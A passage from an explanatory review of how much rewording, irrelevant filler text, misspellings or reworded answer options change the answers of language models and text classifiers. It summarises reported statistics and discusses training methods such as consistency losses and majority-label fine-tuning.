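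After correcting for accuracy, GPT-4.1 is slightly less consistent on the arithmetic questions in GSM8K, where it is far more accurate, than on SimpleQA. The kappa described earlier, which makes this correction, is 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.81 on SimpleQA, although faulty paraphrases may also have contributed to the difference. Without the correction, GPT-4.1 looks much more consistent on GSM8K, where it changed between right and wrong on 30 questions (3.1%), compared with 91 (8.8%) on SimpleQA. Kappa is 0.71 for GPT-4o on MATH-500 and 0.59 for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA.

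The majority answer also hides disagreement among the paraphrases. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 was right on one and wrong on the other of two randomly drawn wordings about 8% of the time, compared with its 3.1% mismatch against the majority. The higher figure is a better estimate of how often two students who type the same problem in their own words would get one right answer and one wrong one.

On the mathematics tests, comparing the numerical values of answers reveals more inconsistency than comparing whether they are right. Llama-3 8B solved 30.0% of the MATH-500 problems. When it was given two random wordings of a problem, one answer was right and the other wrong 11% of the time, but the two answers had different values 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1, which solved 94.4% of the problems, these rates were 3% and 5%. Scoring answers only as right or wrong therefore misses most of Llama-3 8B's inconsistency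 and a smaller share of GPT-4.1's.

### Strict and best-case accuracy

The appendix to the study gives strict accuracy (right in every wording) and best-case accuracy (right in at least one) for every model.

| Model and test | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on the original wording | Best-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B on TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 35.7% | 63.0% |
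| Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA | 7.0% | 16.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |

GPT-4.1 answered about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, but the share it answered correctly in every wording was well under two-thirds. For Qwen-3 4B, strict and best-case accuracy were 46 points apart. The gap is usually widest for models of middling accuracy, partly because a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong has few questions on which its results could vary.

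Faghih and colleagues treat best-case accuracy as a sign of knowledge, and results on SimpleQA give some support for this. Of the questions GPT-4.1 missed in their original wording, it answered 20.4% correctly in at least one other wording. But grading errors can accumulate across a question's nine answers and inflate this score, because one wrongly accepted answer is enough for the question to count as known. They can also lower strict accuracy, where one wrongly rejected answer is enough to fail the question.

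For the two mathematics tests, the published tables contradict each other. One gives GPT-4.1 a strict accuracy of 70.0% on GSM8K, while another gives 87.2%. The other results for the same model help to decide between them. When the majority answer to a question is right, at least half of the individual answers must be right too, so average accuracy can't be lower than the midpoint between strict accuracy and majority accuracy:

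- with a strict accuracy of 87.2%, the midpoint is (87.2% + 93.6%)/2 = 90.4%, which is above the reported average of 89.7%
- with a strict accuracy of 70.0%, the midpoint is (70.0% + 93.6%)/2 = 81.8%, which is compatible with it

The lower figure is therefore more likely to be correct. Since GPT-4.1's best-case accuracy was 96.5%, the lower figure would mean that 26.5% of the GSM8K questions received both right and wrong answers. The main results table gives 15.05% for sets with more than one label, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 27%. Either percentage implies a great deal of variation that the accuracy score doesn't show, since GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 0.4 points under majority vote. But with about eight paraphrases per question, a large part of this variation could also come from faulty paraphrases, even if only a few percent were faulty.

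These results come from question answering scored by label, so they don't directly measure how often a prompted model would send a customer's complaint to a different department if it were reworded. The labels for the two factual tests also depend on agreement among the language models that graded the answers, which probably explains why the results cover only 343 to 419 of the 511 TruthfulQA questions, depending on the model. If the discarded questions had borderline answers, the remaining ones may make the models look more consistent than they were.

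### Irrelevant text before the question

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested newer models in a related experiment that left the wording of the questions unchanged. The researchers put meaningless text before test questions and measured how the answers changed. The text was made of random strings of three to eight letters, about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. A question with this text and the same question without it are equivalent inputs because they have the same correct answer, but they are not paraphrases.

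The researchers tested eight models, including gpt-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used up to 500 questions from each of four tests. Two of these, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

Instead of comparing single answers, Zhang and colleagues estimated how often a model was right on each question. They ran every question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, using ten different fillers twice each. If a model is right in 18 of the 20 runs without filler and 12 of the 20 with it, the change for that question is 60% − 90% = −30 points. They then calculated three scores from these changes:

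- *average change*, the mean over all questions, in which gains and losses cancel out
- *instability*, the mean size of the change regardless of its direction
- *worst-tail degradation*, the mean loss on the tenth of the questions where the model lost most

The average change corresponds to repaired minus broken items, and instability corresponds to repaired plus broken items, except that a question can be partly broken, for example by dropping from 90% to 60%.

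Random variation inflates the last two scores. If a model has exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without filler, two sets of 20 runs will still differ by about 12.5 points on average. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average change, but they all add to instability. The worst tail is inflated further because choosing the questions with the largest measured losses also selects those where chance exaggerated the loss most.

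To correct for this, the researchers simulated experiments in which the filler had no effect. They drew both sides of each comparison from the runs without filler, calculated the scores, and repeated the process 1,000 times. They then subtracted the average result, called the *noise floor*, from the measured score. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 4.6% and the noise floor was 2.2%, so nearly half of the measured score was random variation and the corrected score was 2.4%.

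The following table gives the corrected scores for four cases. Every column after the first is in percentage points. The average gain and average loss are taken over all questions and can be calculated from the other columns, since their sum equals the instability and the gain minus the loss equals the average change.

| Model and test | Average change | Instability | Average gain | Average loss | Worst-tail degradation |
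|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 1.35 | 1.05 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 1.25 | 3.35 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 4.15 | 7.15 | 53.2 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 11.05 | 2.55 | 21.5 |

The gains and losses almost cancel for gpt-5.5, but not for gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which has the highest instability in the study. That model became much more accurate on GPQA with the filler, so comparing accuracy would have revealed a change. High instability alone is therefore not evidence that a comparison of accuracy would miss the change.

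Mistral-Large-3's accuracy on GPQA fell by only three points overall, but it fell by 53.2 points on the worst tenth of the questions (19 of 190). Before the correction, the loss on those 19 questions was 65.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 49 to 79. Zhang and colleagues also used half of the runs to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that chance errors that affected the choice would not also inflate the result. This gave a loss of 61.7 points. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, but it is clearly large.

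Most questions were barely affected. On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions with the largest gains and the 10% with the largest losses together accounted for 88.3% of all the change. When one model's runs were split in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on that test, but the correlation between different models was 0.00. Each model therefore has its own fragile questions, and a developer can't find them by testing another model.

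Three language models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, but adding filler was no more likely to change accuracy on these questions than on others. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model already answered inconsistently without the filler. The correlation was modest (0.21), and inconsistency did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

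### Irrelevant text and paraphrases

The experiment with filler supports part of the argument about paraphrases by showing that gains and losses can offset each other in recent, capable models, even after subtracting random variation. Faghih and colleagues had no comparable estimate of random variation because they relied on fixed decoding to keep the answers stable.

The instability that Zhang and colleagues found after adding 10,000 tokens of meaningless filler doesn't show how often the same models would change their answers to reworded questions. That much filler makes an input far longer, which a paraphrase does not, and a model may handle one change well and the other badly. Length doesn't fully explain the instability, because some remained with only ten tokens of filler. But short and long filler affected largely different questions. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens and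 by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. There is therefore little reason to assume that paraphrases would affect the same questions as either amount of filler.

The effect also depends on the type of text. When the researchers replaced the random letters with web pages, random real tokens or earlier questions and answers, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.37 across the types. Earlier questions and answers produced the most instability, perhaps because they most resemble the task.

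### Misspelled questions

Tran gives a smaller example of changes that cancel out, this time from editing the question while keeping the answer options the same. In a preview of a larger study, several models answered multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Tran took the option to which each model assigned the highest probability as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. This avoids both random sampling and unreadable replies.

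One edit replaced words with ones they are often confused with, such as "their" with "there". The net change in accuracy was close to zero for every model, but about fifty of each model's answers changed. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, roughly 25 went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. If some moved from one wrong option to another, both numbers would be lower.

Misusing "their" is a spelling mistake, not a paraphrase, and it could occasionally change the meaning. Tran also lists twelve questions whose answers went from right to wrong after an edit, in some cases only a doubled space. A separate language model judged that each edited question kept its meaning. The twelve were chosen as illustrations, so they show that such changes happen but not how often.

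Near-zero net change in accuracy is common in this literature, but some edits that preserve meaning do reduce accuracy. In their 2026 Brittlebench study, which Tran cites, Romanou and colleagues found drops of up to 12% after such edits.

### Reworded answer options

In multiple-choice tests, a developer can also reword the answers. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* because such tests are often scored by the probability a model assigns to the exact words of each option. A model that can name the streak test for minerals may still assign a low probability to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" and get the question wrong because of the wording.

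The researchers had a language model write up to five alternative wordings of each option. They tried three arrangements with a small English model of one billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

1. Using the most probable wording of the correct answer, and leaving the wrong answers unchanged, raised accuracy by about 8 points.
2. Using the most probable wording of the wrong answers, and leaving the correct one unchanged, lowered accuracy by about 12 points.
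3. Using the most probable wording of every option lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.5%.

The first arrangement changed the model's choice on at least 8% of the questions, and the second on at least 12%. In the third, these effects largely offset each other, and accuracy changed by less than two points. Someone who saw only the third result might conclude that the wording of the options hardly mattered.

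The first two figures overstate everyday inconsistency, though, because one side of each comparison used the most favorable of several wordings while the other had only one. A randomly chosen rewording would have a smaller effect.

Janeiro and colleagues recommend the third arrangement, which they call ParaEval. To test it, they trained models on text that should contain the same information in different words. They trained one English model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the first scored 44.5% and the second 40.1% with the original options. With ParaEval, they scored 41.5% and 42.7%. On ARC-Easy, ParaEval reduced the gap from 2.3 points to 0.1.

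A difference in accuracy between two models can partly reflect which of them learned from text that resembles the test. This is good evidence that wording affects scores, because translating the text was meant to change the words but not the facts, although translating a text twice can also lose information. ParaEval measures accuracy more fairly, but it does not measure consistency. A model gets full credit if its best wording of the correct option beats its best wording of every wrong one, even if it would choose wrongly with most other wordings.

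The experiments mainly used models of one to eight billion parameters, but Janeiro and colleagues found the same pattern in open models of 70 and 120 billion. Chat systems that write their own answers don't have this problem. In a version of ARC-Easy where models wrote the answer, the one-billion-parameter English model scored 33.1% and its Spanish counterpart scored 33.2%, although they were more than five points apart when choosing between fixed options.

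### Stable labels in news classification

The best evidence against widespread inconsistency comes from a task closer to ordinary text classification. When Maiti and Chowdhury reworded their instructions for sorting news excerpts, most of the models usually kept the same label, even when their output no longer followed the required format. Olmo-3 was the exception, but its labels also varied when the instructions stayed the same.

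Rates of 4% to 10%, such as those for Hermes-3 and Falcon3, are well below the 23% mismatch for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. One possible explanation is that Maiti and Chowdhury reworded only the instructions, so the model always received the same excerpt. An excerpt about a golf tournament contains many words that suggest "Sports", and rewording the instructions does not remove any of them. A factual question from SimpleQA may be only a sentence long, and a paraphrase changes most of it.

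The number of possible answers may also matter. With four news categories, a small shift in the model's probabilities changes the label only if two categories were nearly tied. When a model writes its own answer, many names or dates may have similar probabilities, and the model can also decline to answer. This would explain why labels on GSM8K were so stable for strong models, which assign nearly all their probability to the right result. None of these experiments varied only the number of options, so this explanation is a guess.

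When a prompted model sorts texts into a few distinct categories, the share of labels that depend on the wording of the instructions is therefore more plausibly a few percent than 23%. Errors in format may be a more urgent problem for developers. But this evidence covers only reworded instructions. It doesn't show whether the labels would change if customers phrased the same complaint differently, a kind of change that fine-tuned classifiers often handled badly.

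### Models covered by the evidence

Faghih and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. The most accurate were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and the larger Qwen-3 models, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent, so the newest models may well do better, but estimating how consistent a current flagship is would require a new test.

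Irrelevant text also lowered gpt-5.5's scores, which allows a rough comparison with the older gpt-4.1. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-4.1 lost 19.7 points on its worst tenth of questions and gpt-5.5 lost 10.0. On GPQA, the losses were 22.7 and 12.2 points. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, the losses were almost the same, at 11.8 and 11.0 points, even though gpt-5.5 answered 50.0% of those questions correctly and gpt-4.1 only 30.4%.

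## Why accurate models react to wording, and what training changes

Developers train a classifier by adjusting it to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when its predictions are far from the correct labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For one training example, it is

loss = −ln *p*(correct label | text),

where *p* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the shop's classifier assigns "billing" a probability of 0.9 for a billing complaint, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

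The formula includes only one wording of the complaint. If a paraphrase is not in the training data, the classifier might assign it 0.4 for "billing" and 0.5 for "delivery", and the loss would still be 0.11. The loss does not reward equal predictions on two wordings. The classifier can still become consistent if what it learns about billing complaints carries over to wordings it has not seen.

### A loss with an agreement term

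Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, added a term that does reward agreement. Their models judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the order of the sentences should not matter, and the two orders of a pair are equivalent inputs. For an input *x*, an equivalent input *x′* and the correct label *y*, the loss is

loss = −ln *p*(*y* | *x*) − ln *p*(*y* | *x′*) + λ · *D*.

The first two terms are the usual loss, applied to each version. The agreement term *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the weight of *D*.

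One choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all labels, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a label for the two versions. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to "billing", "delivery" and "faulty product" for the original complaint, and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 for the paraphrase. Then

*D* = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.40) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.50) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.55.

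*D* doesn't include the correct label, so a classifier could reduce the agreement term to zero by giving the same answer to every complaint. The other two terms have to keep the classifier accurate.

### The decision margin

A classifier gives each label a score before it calculates probabilities, and it predicts the label with the highest score. The *decision margin* is the gap between the two highest scores. Rewording the input shifts the scores, and the prediction changes if a different label then has the highest score.

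| | billing | delivery | faulty product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the original | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for the paraphrase | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Shift | −1.0 | +0.7 | 0 |

The margin for the original is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The size of the shift is the square root of the sum of its squares, √(1.0² + 0.7² + 0²) = 1.22. These two numbers limit when a flip can happen:

1. Before the rewording, the old label was ahead of the new one by at least the margin. To overtake it, the new label must gain at least that much on it.
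2. Let *a* be the size of the change in the old label's score and *b* the size of the change in the new label's score. The new label can gain at most *a* + *b*.
3. For any two numbers, (*a* + *b*)² + (*a* − *b*)² = 2(*a*² + *b*²), so *a* + *b* is at most √2 × √(*a*² + *b*²).
4. The size of the whole shift includes these two changes and any others, so it is at least √(*a*² + *b*²).

A flip therefore requires that

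margin ≤ √2 × size of the shift.

In the example, √2 × 1.22 = 1.73, which is more than the gap of 1.5, so a flip was possible. A shift smaller than 1.5/√2 = 1.06 could not have caused one. No factor smaller than √2 would work in every case, because if the old label loses one point and the new label gains one, the gap closes by 2 while the shift has a size of √2.

The inequality does not guarantee that a large shift will flip the prediction. If a rewording raised all three scores by 5, the gaps between them would stay the same, so the prediction would not change.

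A correct prediction counts the same toward accuracy whether its margin is 0.1 or 10, so an accurate classifier can have many correct predictions that a small shift would change. Some of its wrong predictions may also have small margins, and a rewording can correct those. Larger margins do not make predictions more consistent if the shifts grow in proportion. For example, doubling every score would double both the margins and the shifts, and the classifier would make the same predictions as before.

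A prompted model that writes out its answer makes this kind of choice at every token. If an early choice has a small margin, rewording the prompt can change it, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different beginning.

### Margins and consistency in image classifiers

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved this inequality and used it to study whether consistency helps identify wrong predictions. They tested image classifiers, not text classifiers. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating, blurring or compressing it, and calculated a score from how often the label stayed the same and how much the model's confidence changed.

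They compared this score with the model's confidence on the unaltered image, the probability it assigned to its chosen label. They measured both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On clean images, the consistency score did worse than confidence in every family of models. For one family, pretrained networks that the researchers left unchanged, the consistency score had an AUROC 0.057 lower and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

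This may be because, under the inequality, whether a label flips depends on the margin and the shift, and the model's original output already contains the margin. So consistency can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same margin shift differently. Kalita and Singh measured this directly and found an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

Consistency did help when something had made the model's confidence unreliable. It beat the margin on images with added noise, but not on images damaged in other ways. It also separated clean images from those with tiny changes calculated to fool the model, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence.

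In one retinal imaging task, many wrong predictions were stable, so a stable answer shouldn't be assumed to be correct. The results also don't establish that a confident text classifier is consistent, since a paraphrase may shift the scores much more than slightly rotating an image does.

Kalita and Singh also turned the inequality into a test that works without correct labels. For each of, say, 999 inputs, a developer applies the planned changes and records √2 times the largest shift. The 950th smallest of these values becomes the threshold. If a new input's margin exceeds the threshold, the developer certifies the prediction as stable. The chance that an input is certified and its prediction still flips is at most 5%, provided the input comes from the same source as the sample. The bound held in all 84 runs. The proof does not depend on the inputs being images, so a developer could use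 the test for text, but the guarantee would cover only the kind of paraphrase in the sample.

### Surface cues

The margin determines when a shift in scores flips a prediction. One possible reason that rewording shifts the scores is that the classifier relies on surface cues instead of meaning. People who write examples for a dataset often leave such cues by accident. In ordinary inference datasets, for instance, words such as "no" and "nothing" are strong signs of the label "contradiction". If a paraphrase removes the cue, the classifier may change its prediction.

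Srikanth and colleagues tested this on the three sources in ParaNLU where the task is to judge whether a new fact makes a claim more or less likely. They trained a second RoBERTa that was given only the new fact. Without the claim it could not really solve the problem, so a correct answer suggested that the wording contained a cue. They then divided the problems by whether this second model answered the original wording correctly, and measured the ordinary RoBERTa's consistency on each group. The table gives its reweighted P_C, and the share of variance due to wording, calculated from the published figures.

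| Source | P_C, cue likely | P_C, cue unlikely | Share due to wording, cue likely | Share due to wording, cue unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (δ-SNLI) | 91.4% | 84.0% | 35% | 49% |
| Everyday events (δ-ATOMIC) | 87.4% | 86.5% | 37% | 41% |
| Social norms (δ-SOCIAL) | 90.9% | 93.5% | 37% | 39% |

Lost cues are probably not the main cause of the inconsistency. If they were, wording should matter more where a cue was likely, but it mattered slightly or clearly less there in all three sources. Rewording did often remove the cues, since the second model changed its answer on roughly 18% to 29% of the paraphrases. But the ordinary model was just as inconsistent without them.

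This is good evidence that one kind of cue is not the whole explanation. It does not address cues that appear only when the model compares two sentences, such as the number of words they share. It also does not address reliance on a sentence's position, which may cause many flips in Jang and colleagues' swap test.

### Changes that a model can recognise

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, tested a different explanation, that a change to the text harms a model's performance more when the model can easily learn to detect it. They measured this for eight changes, including typos, shuffled words and digits in place of letters. For each change, they randomly gave texts one of two labels and changed only the texts with one of those labels. The change was then the only clue to the label, so the model's accuracy showed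 how well it had learned to detect the change.

The changes to a text that a model learned to recognise most easily tended to reduce its accuracy most when it had not trained on them. Adding altered texts to the training data also helped most with those changes. These results come from tests of four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, business reviews and pairs of questions.

Experiments support the explanation for noise, but it may not extend to paraphrases. The researchers left out changes that produce text indistinguishable from ordinary text, such as swapping "he" and "she", and most good paraphrases would fall into that group. They also measured the drop in accuracy, which doesn't capture answers that become wrong when they are offset by others that become right.

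### Familiar phrasings

A model may also respond better to phrasings that resemble its pretraining text. Faghih and colleagues suggest that two wordings of a question can lead a model along different internal paths, so that it retrieves a fact for one but not the other. They also suggest that models associate particular answers with particular word patterns. They present both mechanisms as likely but tested neither.

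The ParaEval experiments of Janeiro and colleagues come closest to testing whether familiar wording affects scores. Rewording the pretraining text lowered accuracy on the original answer options, which suggests that familiarity does matter, at least when a model chooses between fixed options. The researchers did not count how often answers flipped.

RoBERTa was more consistent on automatic paraphrases than on human ones, which also suggests that familiar wording helps, since paraphrasing models tend to produce common phrasings. For example, Srikanth and colleagues write that such a model is unlikely to turn "the man spraying the car" into "servicemen sprinkling the automobile". But the automatic paraphrases were also closer to the originals, which could also explain the difference.

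### Memorised test questions

Public test questions often end up in training data. A model that has memorised a question and its answer could get the original wording right and fail on a paraphrase. If memorisation were the main cause of inconsistent answers, rewording would make many correct answers wrong but few wrong answers correct.

Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the only reason models react to wording, because rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones. The results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA support this, since rewording corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. If all other changes balance out, the number of memorised answers lost is roughly the number made wrong minus the number corrected, which is about zero here.

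Memorisation and faulty paraphrases could still have contributed to the losses on GSM8K, and nobody has separated their effects. Either could explain a net loss of a few points, but not why so many answers improve.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Srikanth and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning five RoBERTa models that differed mainly in how much text they were pretrained on, from 1 million tokens to about 30 billion. The model pretrained on the least text had 45 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other four had 125 million. Accuracy and P_C both rose with every increase in pretraining.

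Consistency (P_C) rose fastest between 1 million and 100 million tokens. Beyond 100 million, accuracy continued to rise while the share of variance due to wording stayed about the same. If *s* is that share and A is accuracy, then P_C = 1 − 2*s*A(1 − A). With *s* fixed, raising A from 70% to 80% therefore increases P_C. The rise in accuracy alone accounts for roughly all of the later gains in consistency.

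Fine-tuning on more examples had the opposite effect on P_C. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on between 1% and 100% of each source's training examples, which numbered 28,300 to 75,200. With 5% or less, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so it was highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. With more examples, its accuracy rose and its P_C fell.

This result shows that labeled examples in a single wording can make a model more accurate without making it more consistent. It does not show that fine-tuning damages consistency, because the starting model's answers did not depend on its input, and any model that begins to respond to differences between problems can also begin to respond to differences in wording. Combining the training data from all three sources did not improve consistency either. The combined model's P_C was lower on every source, ranging from 86.8%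 to 88.6%, compared with 87.1% to 91.9% for models trained on one source each.

The pretraining method may also affect consistency. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-2, which reads text only from left to right, was generally less consistent than models that read in both directions. On MNLI, swapping the two sentences left 44.0% of base GPT-2's predictions unchanged, compared with 60.3% for base RoBERTa. The evidence is mixed, because BART, which also reads its input in both directions, was hardly better than GPT-2 on QNLI (50.2% against 49.0%). These models also differ in accuracy and training data.

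### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models are usually more consistent, but much of the advantage comes from their higher accuracy. Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the four tests, the original and majority answers differed on 18.0% of questions for the smallest model, 9.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 9.7% for the largest.

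GSM8K's arithmetic questions can be examined more closely because every mismatch means one answer is right and the other is wrong. The last column shows the kappa described earlier, which corrects for accuracy.

| Qwen-3 model | Accuracy on the original wording | Mismatch with the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 17.7% | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 11.4% | 0.61 |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 5.7% | 0.66 |
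| 8 billion | 93.2% | 4.8% | 0.66 |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 3.3% | 0.72 |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 4.1% | 0.67 |

The mismatch rate fell by more than three-quarters between the smallest model and the largest, but kappa rose only from 0.63 to 0.67. Faulty paraphrases probably lower kappa for the best models. Even so, the larger models seem to be more consistent mostly because they make fewer mistakes.

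Choi reports a steeper improvement with size on mathematics questions. For Llama-3.1, the average standard deviation between wordings of a question was 26 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 7 points with 405 billion. But Choi kept only questions on which the 8-billion model was inconsistent, which puts that model at a disadvantage. In the Qwen-3 family, a model with 4 billion parameters was more consistent on these questions than one with 30 billion.

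Faghih and colleagues also ran the six Qwen-3 models with and without long step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency on average, although many flips remained. It may help because the model works out the question's meaning first, which could bring different wordings into a similar form before it answers, but the researchers did not examine the reasoning steps.

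### Joint training on paraphrase tasks

If models change their answers because they have not learned to look past wording, training them to recognise paraphrases should help. Jang and colleagues tested this by training models on an inference task together with two tasks of deciding whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing. The three tasks shared all of the model except the final layer. The table compares these models with models trained on the inference task alone, using the test in which the two sentences swap places but keep their tags.

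| Model and task | Accuracy, alone → joint | Agreement after swap, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base on MNLI | 87.2% → 85.7% | 60.3% → 65.4% |
| RoBERTa-base on QNLI | 92.4% → 90.1% | 75.5% → 76.1% |
| RoBERTa-base on RTE | 66.7% → 67.9% | 66.4% → 86.5% |
| Electra-large on MNLI | 90.7% → 90.6% | 63.3% → 65.2% |
| Electra-large on RTE | 82.2% → 81.6% | 59.2% → 71.0% |
| GPT-2 base on MNLI | 80.4% → 77.3% | 44.0% → 54.1% |

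Agreement rose for all three models on all three inference tasks. Jang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13%, which matches the relative gain; the average gain in percentage points is about 7. Accuracy fell by less than one point on average. The largest gains were on RTE, which has few training examples of its own. Agreement on MNLI still stayed far below that of the human annotators.

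It is less clear whether the paraphrase tasks caused the improvement. The researchers also trained models on all five tasks, including the other inference tasks, and agreement rose by about the same amount on average. Both sets of models were trained on the paraphrase tasks, so comparing them can't show whether those tasks or more varied training made the difference. A model trained on only the other inference tasks together would have been a better control.

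### Consistency losses

Kumar and Joshi tested directly whether rewarding agreement reduces flips. They trained both the ordinary BERT models and the models rewarded for agreement on both orders of every pair, so the agreement term was the only difference in the loss. For that term, they tried the KL divergence and the related Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two.

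| Test | Agreement between orders: ordinary / KL / JS | Accuracy: ordinary / KL / JS |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 96.6% / 99.3% / 98.9% | 89.5% / 87.1% / 89.7% |
| PAWS | 96.0% / 98.1% / 98.1% | 91.1% / 88.0% / 90.5% |
| MRPC | 91.1% / 97.7% / 96.9% | 78.3% / 73.0% / 76.6% |

Adding equivalent inputs to the training data did not fully remove the inconsistency. The ordinary models were trained on both orders with the correct label, but they still flipped on 3% to 9% of the pairs. The agreement term removed most of the remaining flips on QQP and MRPC, and about half on PAWS.

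With the KL version, accuracy was 2.4 to 5.3 points lower. Kumar and Joshi found no significant loss, but on the 36,384 test pairs in QQP, a drop of 2.4 points means about 870 more errors. The choice of test pairs can't explain that many, although differences between training runs may have contributed. The JS version gained nearly as much consistency and lost much less accuracy.

The training also affected later tasks. After further fine-tuning on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the ordinary BERT reached 87.9% accuracy, the KL version 71.2% and the JS version 74.5%. Accuracy on film reviews, where each input is a single text, hardly changed. A model trained to treat both orders of a pair alike may do worse on a task where the two parts play different roles, so inputs that the loss treats as equivalent must also be equivalent for the final task.

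An agreement term can raise accuracy when labels are scarce, because it also lets the model learn from unlabeled texts. In *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, Park, Kim and Kang (2021) replaced about a quarter of the words or word pieces in each text. They chose plausible replacements that were likely to change the model's prediction most, then trained the model to give similar predictions for the original and altered texts.

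With 10 labeled examples per category, this raised BERT's accuracy on news topics from 79.4% to 86.2%. With 2,500 per category, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.3%. Some of the gain may come from the unlabeled texts, which the ordinary BERT did not have. The choice of replacements also mattered, since choosing them at random from the same candidates gave 83.8% with 10 examples. Park and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how much the models' consistency improved.

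### Agreement without correct labels

Developers often have many ways to word an instruction but no correct labels for their texts. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues proposed *swarm distillation* for such cases. The method trains a model to make more similar predictions for two wordings of the same prompt. They reported a relative gain of 14.6% in a kappa measure of agreement.

Swarm distillation draws a model's answers to all wordings towards their average, including wordings that lead to wrong answers. According to Hejabi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues found that the method improved consistency but lowered performance. In Hejabi and colleagues' own experiments, agreement fell by 0.38% and F1, the measure of correctness, rose by 1.40%. The evidence is therefore mixed on both whether swarm distillation improves consistency and whether it reduces correctness.

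*Flip-Flop Consistency*, the method that Hejabi and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the majority answer instead:

1. The model labels a text under every wording of the prompt. If no label has more than half the votes, the method skips the text.
2. The majority label serves as if it were the correct one, and the usual loss trains the model to give it under every wording.
3. A second loss draws the predictions from doubtful or dissenting wordings towards the average of the wordings that chose the majority label most confidently.

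On 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings each, average agreement rose by 11.62% and F1 by 8.94%. Step 2 alone, training on majority answers, raised F1 by 8.36%, so it produced most of the gain in correctness. The method doesn't use correct labels, so it can improve correctness only if the majority answer is right more often than the answer to a typical single wording.

The benefits mostly extended to new datasets and wordings. When the researchers trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64. Models trained on only 5 or 10 wordings also became more consistent on wordings that were not in their training data.

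However, the majority label isn't always right. In the grid used earlier to compare consistency scores, it was right for only three of the five complaints. If the shop trained its classifier until it always gave the majority label, pairwise agreement would rise from 60% to 100%, but accuracy would stay at 60% in every wording. The classifier used to get the fourth complaint right in two of five wordings, and would now get it wrong in all five.

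### Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions

Choi fine-tuned three small language models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. The training examples contained each question and a paraphrase of it. The instructions were to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and check that the model would choose the same option for both. The table gives the average standard deviation between wordings, converted from the published XParaCon scores. A lower figure means greater consistency.

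| Model and questions | Accuracy, before → after | Standard deviation between wordings, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 points |
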